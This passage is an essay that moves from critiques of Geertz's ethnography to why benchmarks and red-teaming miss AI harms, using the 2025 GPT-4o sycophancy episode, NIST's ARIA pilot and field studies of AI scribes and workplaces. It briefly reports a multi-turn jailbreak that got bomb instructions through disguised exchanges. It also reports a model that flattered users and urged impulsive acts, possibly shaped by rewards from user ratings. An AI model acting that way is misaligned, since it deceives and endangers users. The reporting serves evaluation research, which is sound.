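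The sociologist Mark Schneider (1987), in *Culture-as-text in the work of Clifford Geertz*, made much the same distinction. He accepted that the men staked their reputations on their birds and that their bets signalled loyalty or defection. But he called the further step of turning the fights into great literature "entirely unsubstantiated" and implausible. Schneider also proposed a test. If people knowingly send each other messages through a practice, the researcher can ask them to explain the code. If they do it unknowingly, she has the harder job of showing how the practice carries the message and that receiving it affects the audience. Schneider thought Geertz left it unclear which he was claiming.

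Geertz could fairly have answered that people often can't say what a play has taught them. Few people leave *Macbeth* saying it taught them how it feels to lose one's soul. But he could still have put the idea to a few of the men and printed what they said, even though some of them might have laughed at him.

### Putting the conversation in print

The historian James Clifford had asked more broadly, in *On Ethnographic Authority* (1983), why readers believe ethnographers at all. In his account, Malinowski's authority came from having been there, and Geertz's from interpreting a culture as one would a text. Other writers were trying to build their accounts from dialogue or from many people's voices. Clifford observed that the police raid in "Deep play" establishes that Geertz was present and accepted, but that he then disappears from the story, along with the conversations in which he learned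 about cockfighting. The cockfight then reads as a text with a single author, "the Balinese." Another critical essay, *The Authorized Balinese*, points out the irony that Geertz had taught anthropologists to treat cultures as texts, and his own ethnography fared badly when they treated ethnographies the same way.

Kevin Dwyer's *Moroccan Dialogues* (1982) is an example of speaking with the person studied. As Geertz describes it in *Works and Lives* (1988), Dwyer's book consists mostly of interviews with one prosperous 65-year-old farmer about such things as festivals, marriages and quarrels. Dwyer describes the events that led up to each interview and prints his own questions along with the answers. He adds notes wondering why he asked something or what the farmer thought of him. When Dwyer asked permission to make a book of their talks, the farmer compared the talks to a courtroom transcript.

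Dwyer's reasons were moral as well as scientific. He thought anthropologists had chosen all the questions and judged all the answers, and had protected themselves from any challenge by the people they studied. Printing the exchange exposes the anthropologist, because readers can notice a leading question or an answer that doesn't support the conclusion. If Geertz had written "Deep play" this way, readers would know what he asked his landlord, and whether anyone in the village thought cockfighting was all about money.

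Geertz found Dwyer's interviews rather flat, and the samples he quotes support him. In one, Dwyer asks why people have their children circumcised, and the farmer replies that it is a duty. Geertz thought the most vivid character in the book was Dwyer himself, an "almost unbearably earnest field worker" with a severe conscience. He was funnier and more pointed about Crapanzano's own book, *Tuhami*, a portrait of an illiterate Moroccan tilemaker who believed he was married to a camel-footed demon. Crapanzano compares the tilemaker to Jean Genet, Dostoevsky's underground man and the poet Gérard de Nerval. Geertz remarks that the sitter's face becomes hard to find in this portrait, while the painter's is clear enough. This was a fair reply to what Crapanzano had said about the cockfight and *Macbeth*.

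It doesn't excuse "Deep play", though. Crapanzano at least presents one particular man, with his own stories, so a reader who finds the comparison with Nerval silly has some material for disputing it. The more serious limit on printed dialogue, as Clifford himself recognised, is that whoever prints a quotation has also chosen it, cut it and decided what to put next to it. Dwyer asked the questions, translated the answers and wrote the notes. The farmer spoke at length and agreed to the book, but neither gave him control over its argument.

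### "The burden of authorship"

Geertz's general answer, in the last chapter of *Works and Lives*, is that anthropologists cannot hand over the job of author. He lists several "pretensions" by which they try. One is ventriloquism, the claim to speak from within another way of life instead of about it. Another is what he calls dispersed authorship, the hope that the people described can speak in the book directly and on equal terms with the anthropologist. He is especially critical of writers who recast "the people themselves" as co-authors, and suggests that "appropriated" is the better word (p. 140). He argues that all ethnographic descriptions are "the describer's descriptions, not those of the described" (p. 145).

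Geertz considered it "supremely worth doing" to translate people's words exactly, to show how things look to them and to examine one's own assumptions. But he argued that doing these things adds to the author's responsibility, because the author still decides how to do them (p. 146). This is a strong argument against a researcher who writes a book and then says that the villagers wrote it. Saying so makes her look modest and lets her share the blame with them if the book is wrong.

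The argument is weaker against sharing authority over the findings, because someone can have authority over an account without writing it. A biographer can write every word of a biography under a contract that lets the subject correct the facts. An anthropologist could be the sole author of an essay on cockfighting and still agree to let the villagers read it first and to print their objections. Geertz's point about who does the describing is true, but it doesn't show that such an arrangement would be a pretence. It also doesn't answer Crapanzano's complaint, since an author who accepts full responsibility for a sentence about cannibal joy should still give the reader some evidence for it.

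Elsewhere in the chapter, Geertz comes closer to the idea of a conversation with consequences. Earlier anthropologists had assumed that the people they described and the people who read their books were separate groups. This was plainly false after colonial rule ended, and he asked whom ethnographers should now try to persuade: "Africanists or Africans?" (p. 133). He thought ethnography would most likely be used in future for "enabling conversation across societal lines" such as those of religion, class and language (p. 147). This is the same ambition as in 1973, but the people described are now among the readers and can reply.

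### When staying silent does harm

By this time the worry had spread well beyond anthropology. In *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), Alcoff argued that a speaker's social position affects what her words mean and how people receive them. When privileged people speak for less privileged ones, she wrote, they have often made things worse, even with good intentions. She also doubted that anyone can cleanly separate speaking *for* people from speaking *about* them, because describing people helps shape how others see them. Her doubt matters for Geertz, who could otherwise say he had only described the Balinese and never claimed to speak for them.

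One response is to retreat and speak only for oneself. Alcoff thought this was sometimes right but made a bad general rule. People with a platform who stay silent may leave a worse account unchallenged, and can use the rule as an excuse to avoid responsibility. She also thought that no one's speech concerns only themselves, since it affects others too. Alcoff preferred speaking with and to people where the conditions allow it. Where they don't, she proposed that people examine why they want to speak for others and be prepared to resist the urge. They should also consider how their position affects what they say, hold themselves accountable for it, and consider the likely effects of their words.

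In the courtyard in Bali, one of the people Geertz was studying spoke for the Geertzes when he told the policeman about them. He hadn't asked their permission, and part of what he said was untrue. But he knew a good deal about them, he had more standing in that conversation than two foreigners caught running from a raid, and they benefited. If he had insisted that they speak for themselves, they might have spent the night in jail. Apart from the false claim about the tea, he would do well on Alcoff's checks.

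Geertz returned to the subject in *After the Fact* (1995), where he described the accusation that ethnographers, many of whom worked under colonial rule, had taken the voices of the weak much as other imperialists took their labour, "ventriloquizing others, making off with their words". Malighetti quotes part of this passage as though it were Geertz's own judgement, but leaves out the qualification "or so anyway it has come to be argued", which shows that Geertz was reporting others' criticism.

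Geertz still took the charge seriously. He rejected both the conclusion that anthropology is impossible or oppressive and the traditionalists' view that the fuss was a passing fashion. He wrote that the old assumption that "we define, they are defined" no longer held, and that this had made the work harder and less comfortable. He then listed several things people had suggested ethnography might now resemble, including telling a believable story, translating a language and "conducting an intelligible dialogue", but he didn't choose one. After forty years in the field, he may have thought this was the honest answer, but a student starting her first fieldwork would not learn from it what to do differently.

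### What a researcher would have to do

A researcher who wants to understand people well enough to converse with them needs to learn their language, stay a long time and share enough of their life to make mistakes in front of them. She should also try out her interpretations on them, as Geertz says he did with betting and status, and note who agreed, who objected and who had never thought about it. Their disagreement wouldn't necessarily prove her wrong, because people can be mistaken about their own motives. But if every man she asked denied that cockfights had anything to do with rage, she would need good evidence of another kind before she wrote that they did.

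To show the dialogue in print, an ethnographer would have to record or write down what people said at the time, including her own questions, and get their consent to quote them. In the published account she would identify each speaker by a real or invented name and include people who disagreed with her or with each other. She would also explain who translated and how she chose the extracts. Publishing this much detail can conflict with protecting people. Cockfighting was a crime, and in a village of five hundred an invented name does very little to hide who someone is. Geertz left his landlord anonymous, but he named the village, Tihingan, and reported that its chief had organised the illegal fight, then jumped into the river and pretended he had been bathing. The police had already fined the chief, so perhaps the report did him no harm. A fuller transcript could have exposed many more people.

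Sharing authority over the findings takes an agreement before the research starts. The researcher and the villagers would have to settle whether the villagers can change her questions, see her notes, correct her draft or stop her from publishing, and what happens if the two sides disagree. Someone also has to decide which villagers get these powers. Tihingan had four rival kin groups, and Geertz's landlord, who belonged to one of them, was the chief's cousin and brother-in-law. Giving the chief a veto over the essay would have let one family control what the others could say, and the women would still have had no part in it. A fairer agreement might have let each kin group and the women comment separately, and required Geertz to print their comments even where they contradicted him.

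## Why do some harms escape benchmarks and red-teaming?

Months of fieldwork cost far more than a benchmark run, so an organisation has little reason to pay for them unless they find harms that benchmarks and red-teaming would miss. These evaluations can miss a harm for at least five reasons, and for some harms several of those reasons apply at once.

### Five ways to miss a harm

Some harms arise only from the combined effect of many acceptable outputs. Suppose thirty pupils ask a chatbot to help them plan the same essay, and each gets a sensible outline. The essays come out so alike that the teacher can't tell which pupils are struggling. An evaluator who scored the outlines one at a time would miss this problem, because each outline is good on its own.

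Other harms build up over weeks. A man worried about his heart asks a chatbot for reassurance one evening and gets a kind, accurate answer. If two months later he can't sleep without asking again, something has gone wrong, but a red-teamer who spends an afternoon with the chatbot won't see it.

The meaning of an output can also depend on the setting. Doctors routinely write "patient denies drinking" to mean "he says he doesn't drink". An AI note-taker that uses the phrase will match the doctors' reference notes and score well, but a patient who reads the note at home may think his doctor is calling him a liar.

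A system can also harm someone who never uses it. The note-taker might save a doctor an hour a day while the clerk who processes her notes goes home late, because the notes are now twice as long. Testers who ask only users for their opinion will hear from the doctor but not the clerk.

Finally, evaluators may miss a harm because they never thought of it as one. For example, patients might stop mentioning their drinking or trouble at home because an AI scribe is recording the consultation. An evaluator who compared the scribe's note with the recording would find nothing missing.

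People can't write tests for harms they haven't thought of, and the case for open-ended fieldwork is strongest for these harms. Once someone has thought of a harm, they can usually devise a test for it, even if the test is slow or expensive.

### Where have evaluators looked?

Most safety evaluations of generative AI published before 2024 examined only the system's output, not people's interaction with the system or its effects on society. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) call this the "context gap" in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, which reviewed more than 200 evaluations published between January 2018 and 15 December 2023. Weidinger and colleagues report that less than 6% of these evaluations took account of human–AI interaction, and less than 10% considered the broader context.

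Even the evaluations of outputs covered a narrow range. Four dealt with audio and none with video. Another 95 dealt with toxic content or how systems represent groups of people, but 23% of these measured bias by checking whether a system associated certain jobs with men or women. This is partly because developers reuse old tests. Researchers designed Winogender and WinoBias to check whether a language model could work out whom a pronoun refers to, and developers later used them to measure social bias in general. Without more context, Rauh and colleagues wrote, "it is only possible to measure what has already been anticipated". They listed ethnography among several established methods that could help.

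These counts are three years old and cover only English-language publications. They also show where evaluators hadn't looked, but not whether there were harms to find there.

Weidinger and colleagues argue from other industries that testing before release usually misses some harms. Drug companies test a medicine in stages before they sell it, yet some side effects appear only when large numbers of people take it. Reports to a US database helped researchers link COVID-19 vaccines with inflammation of the heart, which led to a warning and a change in the recommended dosage for males aged 12 to 17. The comparison is a good argument for monitoring AI systems after release, but a weaker one for ethnography in particular, since a reporting database was enough to find this side effect.

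Schwartz and colleagues attribute the gap to the kinds of questions each method can answer. Benchmarking suits questions about direct effects, such as how often a system gives the most accurate answer. They assign questions about indirect effects, such as whether AI assistants improve the quality of people's work, to programme evaluation, the kind of study governments commission to learn whether a policy has worked. They also distinguish a third order of effects, the broader changes that may follow from AI's role in society. Their position paper argues for new methods but does not report harms that the old ones missed.

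Red-teamers may have little freedom to follow up odd answers, though this ability should make them better than benchmarks at catching unexpected problems. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 red-teamers and people in related jobs in China. Eleven described red-teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four described it starting just before release. At a social media company, four people divided a list of keywords among themselves and discussed nothing else. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. Another red-teamer's group broke into the system behind a weather-prediction product and paused its sensors, and furious managers then ordered them to stop.

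Few of the interviewees had drawn on research with users. When Ren and colleagues asked whom they were trying to protect, one named teenagers and another named only the customers of her company's shopping platform. One team that did work with users, on a therapy chatbot, found that people often felt confused or dissatisfied when a chatbot sent them standard psychological questionnaires. The questionnaires were fine in themselves, and the team's psychologists had not foreseen the problem.

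The results come from what 17 people, mostly in their twenties, said about their work in interviews. Official keyword lists may also be more common in China than elsewhere, so the results may not apply to red teams at American companies.

Some of the same habits appear more widely. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people in eight countries, most of them doctoral students, who create or reuse collections of red-teaming prompts. Nineteen tested only single exchanges, in which the model answers one prompt. None had worked on red-teaming with an expert from outside computer science. Ten reused other people's collections and generally accepted the categories of harm that came with them. One of these ten had picked a collection with more than a hundred labelled harmful actions and found that most were rewordings of the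 same action.

One interviewee set 22 categories of harm before testing, while another collected what users had tried and sorted it into six types. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues point out that preset categories can miss unexpected harms, but that categories drawn from the material depend more on the judgement of whoever sorts it, a problem ethnographers also have.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

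On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please people. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A week later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained how it had missed the problem.

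Before launching the new version of GPT-4o, OpenAI ran benchmarks of its abilities and behaviour, which the company calls offline evaluations, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one, and the users seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch focused on malicious users. None of the tests before launch tracked sycophancy, although staff had been discussing it in GPT-4o for a while and OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it.

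Experienced OpenAI employees also chat with each new model before launch, in sessions the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some said that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had not specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The company gave the model's good numbers more weight than this vague unease.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it measured how much users liked the model. People often enjoy agreement, so a sycophantic model may score better than an honest one. OpenAI suspects that a similar problem arose in training, where it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

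By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring early use and feedback, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. It then promised to test for sycophancy before launch, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the evidence was qualitative, and to give hands-on testing more weight. It also planned an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback.

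No ethnographer was involved. Employees with good judgement partly noticed the problem before launch, and ordinary monitoring exposed it within days. The case is strong evidence that standard evaluations can miss a serious fault, but it gives no reason to think fieldwork was needed to find it.

Fieldwork might have helped with two things that OpenAI learned late or not at all. The company said it had come to recognise how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus. A researcher spending time with users could have noticed this early, though someone studying usage logs could have too. OpenAI also did not report what happened to people who acted on the model's encouragement, and someone would have had to stay in touch with them to find out.

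### What did NIST's field testing add?

NIST tried to include ordinary users in the evaluation itself in a pilot for its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, the results of which Amironesei and colleagues published in November 2025. Each of the pilot's three everyday scenarios stood in for a more serious risk. An application that reveals the end of a television series might also reveal private or dangerous information. The meal planner stood in for the risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias, and the travel planner for the risk that a model will confidently state falsehoods, such as directions for driving from San Diego to Honolulu.

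The pilot had three levels of testing: model testing, red-teaming and field testing. In model testing, evaluators sent an application a fixed list of prompts, much as in a benchmark. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) report in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that the organisers opened the red-teaming to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled.

NIST printed example scores for three of the seven applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk:

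| Application | Fixed prompts | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing one application with another, but the same application looked different at different levels of testing. The television guide looked fairly safe on fixed prompts, and looked worse with ordinary users than with people trying to break it. At first sight, this is the sort of problem that field testing should find.

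The detailed scores are less dramatic. The 4.29 averages the annotators' 3.58 and the testers' 5.00. On the annotators' labels alone, field testing scored slightly better than red-teaming, which got 3.75. In the questionnaires, testers gave the guide middling marks for being helpful, complete and satisfying, and each of these counted as a risk score of 5.00. A company would want to know that testers found its guide mediocre, but this is hardly a hidden danger. The risk score for revealing spoilers, the harm that the scenario was about, was zero.

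The scores are also provisional. They come from what NIST calls measurement trees, which have individual answers at the bottom and summarise them level by level. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) says these trees are better for describing AI models than for comparing them directly, because methods for capturing the uncertainty in the scores are still lacking.

Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, told GovCIO Media & Research in *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that human testers can help reveal effects "not known ahead of time". The ARIA pilot's questionnaire for red-teamers asked whether they had produced harmful results outside the original scenario, and if so, how. An open question like this takes little effort to include and gives testers a chance to report a harm that no evaluator had listed.

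But the pilot did not cover what field testers did at home. They rated how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, but the questionnaire could not record whether they cooked it, or whether anyone at the table had an allergy the testers had forgotten to mention. In September 2026 NIST issued the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which outlines the components of an evaluation in this style. A hospital could use it to plan a trial of its note-taker, but it would still need to decide in advance whom to recruit, and it might leave out the clerk who stays late.

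### Could better tests close the gap?

A defender of standard evaluations can fairly say that most of these complaints are about the tests people have run so far. Testers can have longer conversations. One researcher whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had shown that a model may refuse to explain how to build a bomb when asked outright, but give detailed instructions after several exchanges that conceal the purpose. Testers could also write a hundred evenings of questions from the man who is worried about his heart, and check whether the chatbot ever suggests that he see a doctor or stop asking.

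They don't have to write the questions themselves. Schwartz and colleagues mention user simulations, which model people's behaviour and evaluate the system's performance at the same time. An AI model playing the worried man could get through months of conversations quickly. Such simulations should work well for detecting chatbots that become more flattering as a conversation goes on.

Simulations are less helpful for learning what happens between conversations. A simulated patient doesn't lie awake after talking to the system, and a simulated nurse will give up on the notes and phone the doctor only if the designers have included a phone and the model uses it. Rauh and colleagues write that when AI systems built on the same base model evaluate each other, they can amplify the blind spots they share. They considered automated evaluation most useful for unsafe outputs and less useful for risks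 that arise as people interact with a system. Simulations have improved since 2024, but checking whether they are realistic still requires comparing them with real people.

Evaluators can also add categories of harm, as OpenAI did with sycophancy. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of code that works but that users often misunderstand and misapply. Evaluators who learn of this after release can then test whether code is easy to read as well as whether it runs. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes how to turn real uses of AI into test scenarios and gives questions for checking each one, such as whether its objective is measurable and reflects a realistic weakness.

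People outside the companies can also identify new categories of harm. Kennedy and colleagues recruited members of the public partly because in-house red teams tend to favour the developers' categories of harm over those that users might name. A related exercise in Singapore covered nine countries and languages, and its results provided data for new benchmarks. Evaluators can go further and design tests with the people a system affects.

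Benchmarks can measure a harm once somebody has noticed it. After a teacher complains about thirty near-identical essays, an evaluator can measure how similar a chatbot's outlines are and repeat the measurement on every rival product, which an ethnographer could not do. But someone has to notice the problem first, and in this example the teacher noticed it without an ethnographer's help.

### Three questions to ask of a field study

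A study can describe a real harm without showing that fieldwork was necessary to find it. Three questions help to tell the difference:

1. Did the researchers observe the harm?
2. Did standard evaluations lack a measure of it, or have one that failed to detect it?
3. Would a cheaper method have found it?

Answering the first question requires separating what a researcher saw, what people told her and what she inferred, as Malinowski did. Answering the second requires knowing something about the tests that existed at the time. Researchers who say "benchmarks miss this" should be able to name the benchmarks they checked. Cheaper methods include a complaints line, a survey, a week of interviews, field testing and a search of the usage logs.

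The GPT-4o update does well on the second question, since OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before launch. It is weaker on the first, because the company observed the model's behaviour but published nothing about what happened to particular users. On the third, the case doesn't support fieldwork, because employees' impressions and two days of monitoring were enough to find the problem.

The third question is easy to answer unfairly because almost any method looks capable of finding a harm that has already been identified. A survey could have asked patients whether they hold things back when a machine is listening, but only if its author already suspected that they might. A cheaper method would have found the harm only if it could detect it and the people using it had some reason to look.

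## What has fieldwork in workplaces and clinics found?

Field studies of AI at work differ in how closely researchers take part. In one, two researchers worked regular shifts for fourteen months, while in another the researcher never entered the buildings she was writing about. In most, a researcher visits during the day to watch and ask questions. These studies have found benefits as well as harms, and some of the harms would have been fairly easy to find in other ways.

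### Busier with AI

In April 2025 Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student at the business school of the University of California, Berkeley, began an eight-month study of a US technology company whose roughly 200 employees had broad access to generative AI tools. She watched people work, sat in on meetings, joined in everyday conversations and conducted more than 40 interviews, but did not do the employees' jobs herself. Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?* reports that she was on site two days a week. Ye told Laura Counts, who writes for the business school, that she and her co-author Aruna Ranganathan had started without a fixed hypothesis about whether AI reduces or increases work.

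The researchers published their first results in *Harvard Business Review* in February 2026, reporting that AI had increased people's work in three ways. People took on tasks that a colleague would once have done, or that nobody would have attempted. They also worked at times when they used to pause, sending a prompt at lunch, before a meeting or in the evening when an idea came to them. And they kept several pieces of work going at once, with AI running in the background while they reviewed code or sat in a meeting. Some ran several AI agents at the same time. People often did these things without being asked.

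The employees were enthusiastic about much of it. While prompting and experimenting, they talked about momentum and being able to do more than before. But when Ye asked them to step back and describe their work as a whole, some said they felt busier, more stretched or less able to switch off. She told Counts that this contrast surprised her most. In *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, the software developer Willison (2026) quotes Ye and Ranganathan describing "a sense of always juggling, even as the work felt productive".

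This contrast is a problem for evaluations that rely on people's immediate reactions, such as NIST's field testing and OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o. At Ye's company, either method would probably have recorded the excitement and missed the tiredness.

Ye also warned that managers could come to expect the higher output, leading people to take on still more work, and that tired employees could eventually make worse decisions. She described these later steps as possibilities, and eight months is a short time in which to observe them. She advised companies to build in pauses before major decisions, batch updates that aren't urgent, and protect time for people to talk to each other.

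The study is still in progress and has no comparison group. Employees might have worked through lunch even without AI if the company was also chasing a deadline or considering layoffs. Ye asked people in interviews what had changed since AI arrived, and memories of how hard one used to work are not very reliable. But she had less trouble than many researchers finding out who was using AI. Workers elsewhere often conceal it, according to *Configuration Work* (2025), a study of language models at work from the Paris university Sciences Po.

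Willison recognised the pattern in his own work. He often has two or three projects running in parallel and feels almost entirely drained after an hour or two, and he has talked to people who are losing sleep because "just one more prompt" is hard to resist. His account makes it less likely that Ye's company was an exception, but a programmer who writes constantly about AI is not a typical worker.

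### What the company's numbers would have shown

Ye didn't measure how much the extra work produced, but *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured output at another software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues review before it is merged. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

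The company reached its target in the tenth month. Some of the rise came in early 2026 for all developers at once, whether or not they used AI, so He and colleagues put the part they can tie to each developer's own use of AI at roughly 1.5 times the earlier output. They checked whether people had simply split their work into smaller pieces, and found that the typical pull request had become larger. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones did not rise. By these measures the mandate was a success, but other figures from the same records are less cheerful:

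| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Activity outside working hours | 7% | 11% |

The number of pull requests grew much faster than the number of reviewers, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The typical reviewer commented about as often as before but gave about twice as many approvals without a comment. These silent approvals are as hard to interpret as the signature on an AI-drafted medical note. Reversals don't establish whether anyone read the code, because He and colleagues acknowledge that reversals miss many defects, as well as code that works but will be hard to maintain.

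The two companies are different, so the table can't confirm what Ye saw. But it shows that someone with access to the logs can find part of it without visiting anyone. Activity outside working hours had risen, as she would have predicted. However, the logs contain only work that leaves a timestamp in the company's systems, and they don't show whether a developer working at nine in the evening is enjoying herself or afraid of missing the target.

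Surveying developers is another way to learn this. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that the growing amount of code to review can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Developers who used AI to help with reviews did not find it easier to keep up. The survey took far less work than eight months at a company, but its designers knew what to ask because they already knew about the mandate and the doubled review load.

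Ye's study does best on the second of the three questions, because a coding benchmark measures whether a program works and would not show that the programmer has stopped taking lunch breaks. Her evidence on the first question is mixed. She could watch people juggle tasks in the office, but she relied on their own accounts of their evenings and of the strain itself. The study is weakest on the third question. The strain came out when people reflected on their work, so forty interviews without the visits might have been enough to find it. Being there probably helped her ask better questions, but her published results don't show how much.

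### Speaking to the ghost in the room

Doctors have had a similar mixture of relief and extra work from AI note-takers. In *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* (2026), Kathrin Cresswell and four colleagues followed a trial in England's National Health Service (NHS) between January and October 2025. The product was linked to patients' electronic records, and some staff also used a second product that wasn't. The researchers interviewed 45 people, including doctors, medical secretaries, managers and suppliers, and spoke to many of the users before the trial and about a month into it. They also spent 16 hours as non-participant observers in two general practices and two hospital clinics, where they saw 29 consultations.

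Many of the doctors liked the note-taker because it let them stop typing, make eye contact and concentrate during conversations with patients. But they found the software missed things, so they began to speak differently. One general practitioner announced each step "as if there was a ghost in the room" and felt "a bit more robotic" as a result. Others worried that they sounded like a parrot. In a hospital clinic, a researcher noted that the clinician spoke to both the software and the patient "somewhat mechanically at times".

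The software had trouble capturing why a doctor had asked a question, so some doctors started to explain their reasoning aloud. Several of them considered this good practice because the patient could follow it too, while others found that it disrupted the way they naturally talked to people. Patients are best placed to judge this, but none of the 45 interviewees was a patient.

A benchmark such as ACI-BENCH cannot detect this change, because it gives every product the same finished conversations. The change may also inflate the products' scores on other tests. A doctor who talks as though dictating will get a more accurate draft and correct less of it. That would raise the share of the draft's text that is kept, a measure Kang and Zhang reported for their company's note-taker. Some of the improvement in this measure could come from doctors adapting to the software, which cannot be detected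 from the measure alone.

The notes also changed. Some doctors found them generic, with little of their own style. One general practitioner needed five minutes to read what had happened at the last appointment, but only 20 seconds when reading their own brief notes. Several others liked the length because a detailed record might protect them if a patient sued. A few said the summaries didn't help them remember the patient the way their own notes did. That could matter at the next appointment, but the researchers followed up too soon to find out.

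The software also didn't save much time. Doctors and secretaries used up much of the time they gained by cutting and rearranging text and adding missing details, such as drug doses. Some staff in general practice gave up on the linked product before the trial ended. None of the participants wanted a full rollout yet, though most were cautiously optimistic about the technology's future. Cresswell and her colleagues note that other studies have found larger savings. Their own study was short and focused on one product, which may not have been very good. The participants were also confident users of new technology, and more reluctant doctors might have had a worse experience.

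The researchers have both the doctors' accounts of the change in speech and a note from an observer in the room, which is better evidence than most of these studies have. But the doctors readily described the change when asked how things were going, so a week of interviews with open questions would probably have found it. The 16 hours of observation mainly confirmed that the doctors weren't exaggerating.

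### A comment box and a forum

A hospital that can't afford interviewers could put a comment box in the software. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines comments from a large US hospital system where doctors could comment on any note the AI had just drafted. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 doctors used the product in 50,123 consultations and left 467 comments. Of the comments about safety, the largest group, with 72, concerned drug errors, such as misspelled names, wrong doses or missing instructions for tapering off a medicine. Others reported invented diagnoses or words that the software had attributed to the wrong person.

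Errors like these can seriously hurt someone, and a comment box open during 50,000 consultations is much more likely to catch the rare ones than a researcher watching 29. But the box can't show how common they are. Only 55 doctors used it, and one of them wrote 151 comments. A group of complaints about missing details in sleep medicine seems to come from a single specialist. The other 415 doctors wrote nothing, and Dai and colleagues point out that a doctor may well correct a mistake without reporting it. Fewer than one consultation in a hundred produced a comment, whereas Fox and colleagues found at least one failure in almost a third of the notes they checked under their strict procedure. The products and methods were different, but the gap is too large to treat an empty comment box as a sign of accurate notes.

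None of the groups of comments was about doctors changing how they speak. This is unsurprising because the comment box was for feedback on the note, so a doctor who had spoken like a robot but received a good note had no problem with it to report.

Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan (2026), in *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, collected 2,267 passages about AI note-takers from 162 threads, posted between 2023 and 2025 on four Reddit forums where clinicians can raise any complaint they like. They call their method netnography, or online ethnography, but they gathered the posts with a program and didn't take part in the discussions, so in practice they studied online traces.

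Contributors described many of the errors that had turned up in the comment box. They said that software confused male and female patients, and that an app crashed in the middle of appointments and lost the recordings. Experiences varied a lot. One person reported spending about 80% less time on clinic notes, and another had never seen an invented statement. Atiku and colleagues could not verify any of this, or even that the contributors were clinicians, and they call the problems "reported" throughout.

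The forums were most useful for explaining why mistakes go uncorrected. One contributor said that a system that rewards productivity above everything else discourages people from proofreading. Another admitted that every note needs a careful review but doesn't always get one. If they are right, a hospital could buy a more accurate note-taker and still have doctors signing notes carelessly, partly because of how it pays them. Ethnographers look for this kind of explanation, but checking it would require observing doctors on the ward or examining review times and pay.

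The search limited what Atiku and colleagues could find. Most of their queries paired a product name with a word such as "error", "wrong" or "hallucination", and their program kept a passage only if it matched a list of expected failures, remedies or stages of work. The search could easily have missed a post by a doctor who had begun to sound like a parrot. Someone who had read the forums for a few months would have been more likely to notice it.

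### Work that the scanner can't see

Unlike doctors in the NHS trial, who could stop using the note-taker, workers in Amazon's warehouses can't opt out of the system that tracks them. In *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) describe how handheld scanners, workstation computers, cameras and a phone app record what each person does and calculate a "rate", the number of items handled per hour. Workers whose rate is too low can lose their jobs. According to workers' posts, new recruits who fetch items from the shelves need a rate of over 200, and in peak season the figure is 420.

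EunJeong Cheon spent two years on the research without entering a warehouse. The researchers chose not to ask Amazon for access because they expected the company to restrict what they could publish. From September 2020 Cheon read three online communities run by workers, at first for two or three hours a week and later, during two periods of about two months each, for at least twenty hours a week. She compiled a glossary of the workers' jargon, visited a union event and interviewed 16 people from 16 warehouses in 12 US states, for an average of 81 minutes each. Many others turned her down. Most mentioned their non-disclosure agreements or said they had no energy left to talk, and some didn't believe that she had no connection with Amazon.

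Some workers did not know when they started how the company measured them. One found out only when managers told him his rate, and he wondered how they knew. Workers also explained that the system tracks some jobs closely and can't track others at all. A packer scans every item, but workers who clear away empty containers or restock the packing stations don't use a computer, so managers have to enter their work by hand. One woman who trained new staff had to type in a code for her time, because otherwise the computer would record her as "doing nothing".

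The scan count may be accurate in such a case. Engineers could test the scanner and find no fault, and the trainer would still have to prove that she had been working. In Geertz's terms, the scan rate is a thin description of a day's work, and the company uses it to make decisions about people's jobs.

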